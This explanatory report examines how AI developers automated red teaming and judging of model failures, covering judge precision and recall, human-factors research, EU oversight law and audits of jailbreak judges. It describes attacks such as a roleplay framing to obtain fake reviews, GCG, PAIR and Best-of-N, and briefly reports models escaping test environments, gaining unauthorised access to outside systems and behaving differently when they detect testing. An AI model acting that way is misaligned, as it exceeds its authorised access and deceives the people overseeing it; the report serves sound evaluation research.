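# What AI developers lose when people stop reading raw model failures

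## How model failures are found and judged, and where people stopped reading

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes do things that their developers forbid. They produce abuse or false claims, help with crimes or, when they work as agents with control of a computer, take actions that nobody authorised. Developers search for such failures by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. In the early 2020s, people did most of the work of writing the attacks, reading the answers and judging them. Developers have since handed much of this work to other models. One model attacks, another judges whether the attack worked, and staff often see only a percentage or a summary.

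Staff then read fewer raw failures. A raw failure is the full text or record of a model doing something it should not, before anyone has labelled, scored or summarised it. Reading raw failures is slow, costly and sometimes distressing, so developers have good reasons to do less of it. But it may also be how staff learn the ways a model fails, and without that knowledge they are badly placed to oversee the model.

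### One failure, from the prompt to the release decision

In a mild, invented example of a failure, a developer forbids its assistant to write fake customer reviews. When a tester asks outright for a five-star review of a kettle, the assistant refuses. The tester then asks for a monologue from a play in which a retired baker called Marjorie tells the audience about the kettle she bought. The assistant writes ninety words of first-person praise that anyone could paste into a shop's website, and adds, unprompted, that four stars will look more convincing than five. The transcript is the complete record of this run: the instructions, the messages and, for an agent, every tool call and its result.

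*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on its models. The workers largely chose their own topics. After each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one, so they had to read what the model wrote. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers put in little thought, filling in a template that requested insults beginning with a given letter.

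In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the writing of test questions in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, the target model replied, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) picked out the offensive replies. The classifier marked 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions as offensive, or 3.7%. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for getting offensive replies, and in one version the share rose above 40%. But 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The model was mostly repeating one kind of question, which nobody could have learned from the 40% figure alone.

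Google later built this into routine development. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes using Gemini models as both attackers and judges, with the judges' scores serving as the attackers' reward. The system generates thousands of informative examples an hour for each area of concern. People still supply some of the rules: policy experts help write policies into the judges, and staff review the guidelines that Gemini drafts. A person might write the ban on fake reviews, while a model writes the test cases, such as the one about Marjorie.

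To label the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues asked each attacker to rate their own success from 0 to 4, and had three more people read and rate each of 1,000 transcripts. The raters agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. A model also gave every conversation a harmlessness score, so automated scoring is as old as the large human red teams. But every transcript in the 2022 collection still had at least one human reader, the person who wrote the attack.

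An automated judge is a classifier or language model that decides whether an output is harmful or an attack succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found classifiers in 39, language-model judges in 35 and human annotation in 13, often in combination. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. These counts suggest that researchers often adopt whatever definition of harm is built into their tool, though companies may work differently. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count Marjorie's monologue as a successful attack, while one whose list of harms leaves out deception might count it as harmless.

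The labels are then combined into an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced harmful output. Red teams traditionally described the weaknesses they found and the attacks that exposed them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that developers and researchers increasingly use red teaming to produce numbers for comparing systems. In such a rate, Marjorie is one success among perhaps ten thousand attempts, with no record of the play or the remark about four stars.

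Rates and summaries inform the release decision. Google runs its final "assurance" tests separately from the team that develops the model. The testers give that team high-level findings but withhold the individual prompts so that nobody can tune the model to them. This precaution is sensible, but it means the people best placed to fix a failure may never read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing published with the model, opens with a similar summary, which reports a rate of harmless responses slightly below the previous model's, "mainly on requests about illegal substances".

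People still take part in the process. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers still help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that outside testers contribute to launch decisions. Its broad check on behaviour, though, is an "automated behavioral audit". According to an outside summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, people write about 1,150 scenarios by hand, an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions with each model under test, and a judge model scores them on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic's alignment researchers also review transcripts manually when they explore simulated workplaces for bad behaviour, and publish the most telling as case studies. The security company Gray Swan takes attacks from public competitions, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. So people still write rules and scenarios at the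 start and read a selection of the results at the end, but in between they have mostly stopped reading each answer as it arrives.

### Why developers automated the reading

The most obvious reason people stopped reading is volume. Reading the 38,961 attacks from 2022 at one minute each would take one person about 16 working weeks. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Reading those at the same pace would take roughly 4,000 years of full-time work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that paid contractors held 133 million exchanges while the company's filters for bioweapons content were off.

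A minute is also far too little for an agent's transcript. According to OpenAI's November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, that coding model can work over millions of tokens in a single task. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so one million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A reader could skim much of that, since it would be code and tool output, but reading one such run carefully could still take a working week.

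Human work costs more as volume grows. In 2022, Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, the half-million questions that Perez and colleagues generated would have cost between $750,000 and $950,000, not including the cost of checking labels. Experts cost more than crowdworkers. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, a red-teaming system built on its model Claude. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), reports the company's statement that Anvil cut the time needed to find some weaknesses from weeks to hours.

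Exposure is the amount and intensity of disturbing material that a worker must read, see or write. Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about it in advance, let attackers choose topics they could tolerate, and gave reviewers a preview so they could skip a conversation. The reviewers they surveyed mostly felt fine, but the industry professionals they consulted treated psychological harm as a known risk of such work.

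Reading failures from ordinary use raises privacy concerns because they occur in customers' own conversations. Developers can test on invented conversations instead. To check whether a malicious email could trick Gemini into sending a user's secrets to a stranger, Google had the model write conversations containing made-up passport numbers.

The four reasons do not all apply to the same material. The transcript of a coding agent deleting the wrong files is long and dull, but people do not need to be protected from reading it. A red-team attack that extracts a page of abuse is short and unpleasant, but reading it does not compromise any customer's privacy. A developer that automates all its reading at once therefore also gives up reading that people could still do.

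### Three things a developer can lose

People who worry about this change often confuse three losses: wrong labels, unnoticed kinds of failure, and staff who can no longer explain or predict failures. A developer can suffer any one without the others, and each needs a different test.

**Wrong labels.** Suppose the judge passes Marjorie's monologue as harmless because it is part of a play. Two measures describe this sort of error. Precision is the share of the outputs a judge flags that are truly harmful. Recall is the share of the truly harmful outputs that the judge flags. Say that four of ten outputs are harmful, and that the judge flags three, two of them rightly. Its precision is two out of three, or 67%, and its recall is two out of four, or 50%. The reported attack success rate is 30%, although the true rate is 40%. In general,

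reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision,

because flagged outputs times precision, and harmful outputs times recall, both count the outputs that are harmful and flagged.

A judge can report the correct failure rate even when many of its labels are wrong. If it flags four of the ten outputs and is right about two, precision and recall are both 50%, and the reported rate matches the true 40% even though four of the ten labels are wrong. Reading only the flagged outputs can make the reported rate less accurate. In the original example, staff who check the three flagged outputs and remove the false alarm will lower the reported rate from 30% to 20%, further from the true rate. Google describes a manual review of flagged content, which found that the apparent violations were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Such a review tests precision. To detect missed failures, people have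 to label a random sample that includes outputs the judge passed, and compare their labels with the judge's.

Human checks also have known weaknesses. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, as when a reviewer glances at one label in a thousand because the last hundred were right. Automation bias means following the system's advice despite available evidence against it, for example by accepting the label "harmless" even though Marjorie's monologue is on the screen.

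**Unnoticed kinds of failure.** Suppose the judge correctly files the monologue under "fake reviews". The unrequested advice about four stars is a different sort of misbehaviour, in which a model volunteers help with deception. The developer has no category for it, so it goes unrecorded even though the label is correct. Human red teams had this problem too. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to tag transcripts from a list of 20 topics, the reviewers often chose "Other". Among the nearly 39,000 attacks collected, the researchers saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code. Staff who tried the models informally also found "roleplay attacks", similar to the Marjorie example, that were missing from the released collection.

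One sign of this loss is that a developer finds a failure in its old transcripts only after a similar one is disclosed elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and Anthropic reviewed its own records in response. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. A developer can also check for missed failures before another company has an accident, by asking people to read randomly chosen transcripts without a list of categories and describe whatever looks wrong. If these readers keep finding behaviour that no category covers, the developer has been missing it.

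Institutional understanding is what an organisation's staff can correctly explain and predict about how its models fail, and can act on. Staff may lack it even when the labels are accurate and the categories are complete. For example, a dashboard might show that fake-review attacks succeed 12% of the time, mostly when the request is framed as a play, while the staff have no idea why a play works or whether a podcast script would. One possible cause is deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after automation has taken it over. An organisation can also lack this understanding without anyone losing a skill, if it hires people who have never read transcripts.

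A published rate can leave outsiders in the same position. In November 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discussed a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal signs that it was being tested scored 6 or more out of 10, meaning that a judge had linked them to a concrete choice. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's staff may know more than the company published. A developer could check what its staff know by showing them a set of new attacks before the test, asking which will succeed and why, and scoring the answers. If staff who regularly read transcripts predict no better than colleagues who see only the dashboard, the reading has not helped them, at least with this task.

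Developers might not need such understanding for every repair. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and used benchmarks to judge whether the fixes worked. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to tests that the agents had not trained on. A developer could in principle find, count and repair a failure this way without anyone being able to explain it. But people had already noticed, described and built benchmarks for all ten failures. Someone would have to read the remark about four stars and find it odd before anyone could build a benchmark for it.

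## The argument that reading builds understanding, and the argument against it

The worry about staff no longer reading raw failures depends on four claims. The first is that automation reduces how many raw failures staff read. The second is that reading them teaches staff how a model fails, which lets them predict new failures. The third is that people need this understanding to oversee a model. The fourth is that they can't get it any other way, such as from a dashboard, an archive of old cases or another model. If any of these claims is false, there is much less reason to worry. For example, if a developer's summaries taught staff as much as the transcripts do, staff could stop reading the transcripts with little harm.

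Each claim needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation reduces contact | Each member of staff reads fewer transcripts after the developer adopts automated judges | Staff read as many as before, or a more useful selection |
| Contact builds a working picture | Regular readers predict new failures better than colleagues who see only rates | Readers predict no better, or merely feel more confident |
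| Oversight needs the picture | Teams that have it catch wrong labels, find new kinds of failure or block bad releases that other teams let through | Teams without it find and fix failures just as well |
| Nothing else supplies it | Staff with good summaries, search tools and practice exercises still do worse than readers | They do as well as readers |

Comparing readers with non-readers at one company could mislead, because the staff who choose to read transcripts may already have understood the model better. A developer would get a more reliable comparison by choosing the readers at random.

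Even the claim that developers now have less contact with raw model failures is less certain than it looks. Their staff plainly read a smaller share of model output than they did in 2022. But a team that read 1,000 transcripts a month then and still reads 1,000 has just as much to learn from, even if its models produce far more. The evidence that people read less in absolute terms is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects made fewer comments per line as the amount of code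 grew. All of this evidence concerns code, and someone who has stopped reading code might still read transcripts of a model's failures.

### Bainbridge's operators

The claim that direct contact with a system builds understanding is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of process plants and aircraft cockpits automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Because it tends to fail when something unusual has gone wrong, taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation did, but the operator no longer gets regular practice.

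Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which in Bainbridge's view "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Bainbridge feared that the first people to monitor automated plants were "riding on their skills" from years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

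At an AI developer, the automated judge would handle the clear cases and staff the disputed ones, such as a monologue that may or may not count as a fake review. Staff who wrote attacks by hand in 2022 might keep judging these disputed cases well for years, so the developer would see no decline until it depended on people hired later. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues similarly that junior staff in product development lose "the formative work that develops tacit judgment" and may not recognise when an AI's output is wrong.

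Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to red teaming, because part of it concerns speed. Plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over suddenly has no time for that. A red team can spend a week on one transcript, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The point about speed matters more for staff who supervise agents live.

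A more serious objection is that reading failures may not build understanding. Bainbridge's operators learned by acting and seeing what happened, and they did badly as monitors. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour, and adds that people keeping a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person who writes an attack, guesses the reply and then reads it gets feedback on the guess, but someone who confirms 500 of a judge's labels in a shift is much more like the operator filling in the log.

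Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is about people who supervise AI agents and draws on other researchers' experiments on complacency and loss of skill. If they are right, a developer worried that its staff no longer read raw failures could make the problem worse by having more of them approve more transcripts. They recommend breaks, deliberately planted errors and regular practice without AI help.

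### What a summary leaves out

A transcript may teach an attentive reader something that a good summary could not. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason to think so in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. Similarly, a red teamer who has tried thousands of prompts may sense that a model will refuse a villain but help a kindly retired baker, yet have no rule to write down for colleagues.

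Handbooks cannot pass on a hunch that nobody can put into words. But such a hunch may be wrong, and the company loses it when the person who has it leaves. It may also be out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model. Classifiers offer another alternative to experience, because they can learn from labelled examples to recognise patterns that nobody has described. The developer can then detect the failure, though its staff may still be unable to explain it or predict the next one.

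In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe discuss organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power stations. They describe staff who are reluctant to simplify and keep asking about details that a convenient label would discard. AI developers who fix their list of categories in advance are more likely to lose such details, since people who grade outputs often change their criteria as they read. Weick and Sutcliffe drew mainly on organisations with good records, though, so it is hard to tell how many accidents this reluctance prevented.

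Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, apply this thinking to red teaming. They argue that the three usual reasons for automating it, which are lower cost, less harm to workers and greater scale, each overlook something. Tools that only save time don't support red teamers' proficiency. A tool could instead generate variations on a prompt an expert has written, so that the expert keeps practising. Removing people to spare them distress can also take away their agency, the power to shape the work and make meaningful decisions in it. And attacks that developers standardise to run on every model may lack adaptability, because harms such as misinformation depend on local context.

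Their evidence comes from content moderation, which means finding and removing harmful posts on online platforms. Moderators often develop specialist knowledge, for example in identifying terrorist material, while automated systems have removed pictures of women breastfeeding that broke no rule. But this is a position paper with no new data, and it relies on the researchers' earlier study of content workers. It does not measure whether red teamers get worse when they lose contact with failures. A workshop proposal by Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, describes the same tension between scale and expertise and has no findings either.

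### The case for counting instead

Someone could accept everything Bainbridge wrote about process plants and still think that AI developers should let people stop reading. One reason is that readers are poor judges of how common things are. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people listen to lists of names. When the women on a list were more famous but the men slightly more numerous, most listeners thought they had heard more women. Similarly, a staff member who remembers Marjorie may push to fix theatrical prompts even though a plain request in another language succeeds far more often.

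Readers can also misjudge a failure rate by chance because they see so few runs. Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs and each reader takes 100 transcripts at random. About 13% of readers will see no failures, and about 14% will see four or more, which suggests a rate at least twice the true one. A judge that scores 100,000 runs has almost no sampling error. It will mislabel some runs, but the developer can correct the rate with a sample that people have labelled.

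Reading random transcripts is close to useless for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a person would have to read about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

Some failures also can't be seen in any single transcript. If a model gives slightly worse advice to people who mention their nationality, each answer may look fine, and the difference will show only when thousands of answers are compared. Jacob Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an assistant model to answer questions about such patterns. The assistant would learn from many experiments on another model. Staff could then ask, for example, whether that other model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity. The assistant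 would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it. If this works, part of the developer's understanding would be stored in a tool that any staff member could consult, and would remain available after the developer's best red teamer left.

Raw transcripts may also be getting less informative. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", according to Fortune (2026). Advanced models can manipulate what they write, and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any reasoning. Another OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are losing their value as test subjects because they increasingly recognise when people are watching, and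 so will seem safe even when they are not. Someone who reads such transcripts carefully could become confident in a false picture. An automated judge reading the same transcripts could be misled too, so this is more a reason to distrust transcripts than to prefer automated readers.

Finally, users may learn how far to trust agents, much as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues consider this objection and answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running. Their answer is weaker for red-team transcripts, which staff can read afterwards at their own pace.

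The case for counting is very strong when the goal is to measure how often a known failure happens, but much weaker when it is to find failures that nobody has named. In the example above, 87% of people who read 100 random transcripts would see a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, and some of them might find it odd. A judge with no category for that failure could score 100,000 runs without reporting it. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms in 1983, asking who notices when the alarm system itself stops working properly. Steinhardt's assistant might narrow the gap by searching for new situations in which a familiar kind of misbehaviour occurs, but someone still has to think of what to ask it.

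Bainbridge also speculated that operators might learn less about a plant from a display so clear that they could take it in without thinking, because research on memory suggested that people remember data better the more they have had to think about its meaning. A developer could test this by giving some staff summaries of failures and others the transcripts, then comparing their predictions.

### Why a better judge can leave weaker staff

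A developer might accept some loss of skill as the price of a better judge. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out the economics of that choice. In their model an organisation finds errors with an automated checker and with staff whose skill costs money to maintain. They write K for the staff's skill, G for how informative the checker is while it works, and m for the probability that staff and checker together miss an error. The argument depends on one condition:

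∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0

More skill always lowers m, but the condition means that it lowers m by less when the checker is better, because the checker already catches most of what a skilled person would have caught. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the errors it prevents will therefore provide less training as its checker improves. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the reduction in training need not come from complacency.

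Gan and Gan illustrate this with a numerical example. With their least informative checker, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first stops working. With the most informative one, it detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it has let routine practice lapse, and detection falls to 21.5% when the checker stops. Retraining then closes most of the gap within ten periods. Staff can also raise detection immediately from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%.

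Promising to retrain staff after a failure does not protect the organisation until the training takes effect. If that takes four periods and staff lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs.

These figures come from assumptions, not from a real workplace. They also describe a checker whose failure everyone notices. An automated judge keeps issuing labels when a new kind of harm appears, so nobody knows that it is time to retrain, and poor detection could last much longer than in the example.

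However, the model only partly supports the claim that nothing can replace contact. Gan and Gan allow that simulations or specially designed exercises might maintain people's skills as well as routine work does, and say that organisations would have to check this task by task. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Old transcripts with the labels removed could give staff practice, but only on failures the developer already knows about.

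### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act describes what informed oversight should involve. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must deliver them in a form that lets overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. An overseer therefore needs a working understanding of how the system fails, enough independence to disagree with it, and the power to act.

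Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether overseers have acquired that understanding. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and that the Act only requires enabling awareness of it. This duty falls on the supplier, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer trusted a system too much often requires knowing the right decision, and in many cases nobody does. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament came closer to Bainbridge, warning that people who work alongside such systems "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", but the final Act has no such passage.

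These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment also softened a separate duty on companies that supply or use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

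Once Article 14 applies, it will cover high-risk systems in use, so a developer could comply without anyone on its red team reading a transcript. People may also be unable to do what such laws require. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies describe, and that the policies can create a false sense of security. If that is also true of AI developers, getting staff to resume reading transcripts would improve their understanding but not necessarily their control.

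Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that requires staff to show they understand what they are building before they develop it further. They propose one in which independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, who would have to answer without AI help, as in a thesis defence. If they failed, the work would stop until the team could explain it. The auditors would expect them to understand the design thoroughly and know the main findings well, but to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour only as far as the industry as a whole understands them.

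## Audits of automated judges against human labels

Wrong labels are easier to measure than unnoticed kinds of failure or poor understanding. Researchers have people and the automated judge label the same outputs, then count the disagreements. In the audits from 2025 and 2026, agreement ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance. Some judges are worse than others, but much of the variation comes from which outputs the researchers checked and whose labels they treated as correct.

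### An audit with judges close to chance

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) randomly drew 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. They gave these to four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 32 billion.

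They used five attack settings. The simplest was to make the request directly, several times. GCG adds a string of odd characters, chosen by a computer search to make the model start its answer by agreeing. A variant of GCG uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's answers. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of the request with randomly changed characters and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful.

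This produced far more responses than people could read. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran the automated judge StrongREJECT over all of them and had people label only responses that it flagged. The team labelled 2,370 of these, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272. They rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. A response could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work, because the labellers were rating whether the model had tried to comply.

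Of the 6,642 responses the filtering judge flagged, people considered 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. The other 78% were false alarms. The paper's text gives 78% as the harmful share, but its own counts show the reverse.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. Half of these responses were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one Llama model and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. Moving the cut-off between "harmless" and "harmful" did not help much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from the Llama model, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher in only 48% to 64% of cases, depending on the attack.

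Having several judges vote may not fix this, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Schwinn and colleagues also measured how often a judge was right when all the others were wrong. Three judges that were right on 51% to 59% of responses overall were right on only 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, each would have done about as well on these responses as on any others.

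People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful responses it missed, and the audit cannot measure recall. This selection also made the test unusually hard, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The remaining responses were either harmful or wrongly flagged by StrongREJECT.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on doubtful cases. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 responses are plain refusals, which a judge labels correctly 99% of the time, and the other 1,000 are doubtful cases, which it labels correctly 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 94.6%. A developer could truthfully report that figure even though the judge does little better than chance on the cases that determine whether an attack worked.

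### Why other audits report better results

Many papers that use an automated judge include a small audit of it, and these audits often find high agreement with human labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed on 91%.

Agreement tends to be lower when researchers deliberately choose difficult cases. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) describes an audit of 250 responses that oversampled those the judge had scored near its cut-off. The judge and a human annotator agreed 80% of the time. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automated judges had disagreed. Two people labelled them and resolved their disagreements, but still considered 108 ambiguous or only partly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human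 label on 103 of the remaining 132, or 78%. These audits cover different models and tasks, so the choice of responses may not fully explain the lower agreement.

Wan and colleagues show the same effect within a single set of responses. Eight automated judges agreed about most of the responses, because most were easy, but disagreed about most of the harmful ones. The researchers ran the judges on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the GCG attack, and one researcher labelled every response. All eight judges passed the same 918 responses and flagged the same 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher considered harmful.

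The audits found errors in both directions. GPT-4o-mini made 14 mistakes on the 200 responses above, and 13 of them were harmful responses that it passed. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a judge whose flags were right 94% of the time but which passed 26 harmful responses out of 270 checked, most often because the harm was subtle. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an audit of agents that keep a memory of past conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged too much, with recall of at least 0.95 but precision of only 0.50 to 0.69. A developer therefore has to audit its own judge on its own material to tell whether a reported rate is too high or too low.

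### Correcting a reported rate

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that three people had already labelled, and took the majority vote as correct. The set included responses that judges would pass as well as ones they would flag, so Gao could measure both precision and recall. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, which its developers had trained for this job. The others were small general-purpose chat models with a short instruction to say whether the response complied with the harmful request.

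Gao's figures imply that people judged about 270 of the 596 responses harmful, a true attack success rate of 45.3%. The rates in the last two columns of the table below follow from the same figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
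| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

If a developer uses the HarmBench classifier and reports that 52.9% of attacks succeeded, multiplying that rate by the classifier's precision removes the false alarms and gives 44.1%, close to the rate from human labels. Gao recommends publishing the corrected rate beside the original, and Schwinn and colleagues use the same correction.

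A second developer scores exactly the same responses with Qwen2.5-7B and reports 8.4%. Correcting for precision lowers this to 7.9%, which is even further from 45.3%, because this judge's main fault is that it misses harm. To allow for that, the developer must also divide by recall, and 7.9% divided by 0.174 is about 45%. The full correction is the earlier formula rearranged:

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall

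It works perfectly here only because the precision and recall come from the same 596 responses. Both may be quite different on new responses. HarmBench's developers built this dataset to validate their classifier, so the classifier may perform better on it than elsewhere. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, the same classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses, a recall of 56% compared with 97% on this dataset. The chat models might also improve with better instructions, since Gao did not try to optimise them. All three chat models are much smaller than the models that AI companies use as judges.

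Precision also falls when harm is rarer, even if the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless responses stay the same. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. Suppose a developer uses the classifier, with the same error rates, on a safer model whose responses are harmful only 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, it will flag about 19 of the 20 harmful ones and 156 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported harm rate is about 17.6%, but precision is now only 11%. Multiplying the reported rate by the old precision of 0.835 gives a "corrected" rate of 14.7%, more than seven times the true 2%.

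Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that allows for this:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. Solving the formula for the true rate in this example gives the correct 2%. But when harm is rare, small errors change the answer a lot. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 16%, the estimate would fall to 0.7%.

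### When errors change which model looks safer

A judge's errors preserve the ranking of models if they occur at the same rates on every model, but can distort it if the rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

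Something similar happened with the two Llama models that Wan and colleagues tested. Their annotator found that attacks succeeded on 4.2% of responses from Llama 2 and 5.0% from Llama 3, which is no meaningful difference. The HarmBench classifier's rates of 4.4% and 1.9% would make Llama 3 look safer, while the rates of 3.5% and 7.7% from OpenAI's moderation classifier would make it look less safe.

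The researchers could explain both results by looking at the individual mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's classifier read only the response, without the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

OpenAI's classifier gave a success rate of 5.6% across the two models, close to the annotator's 4.6%, but only 13 of its 58 flags matched the annotator's labels.

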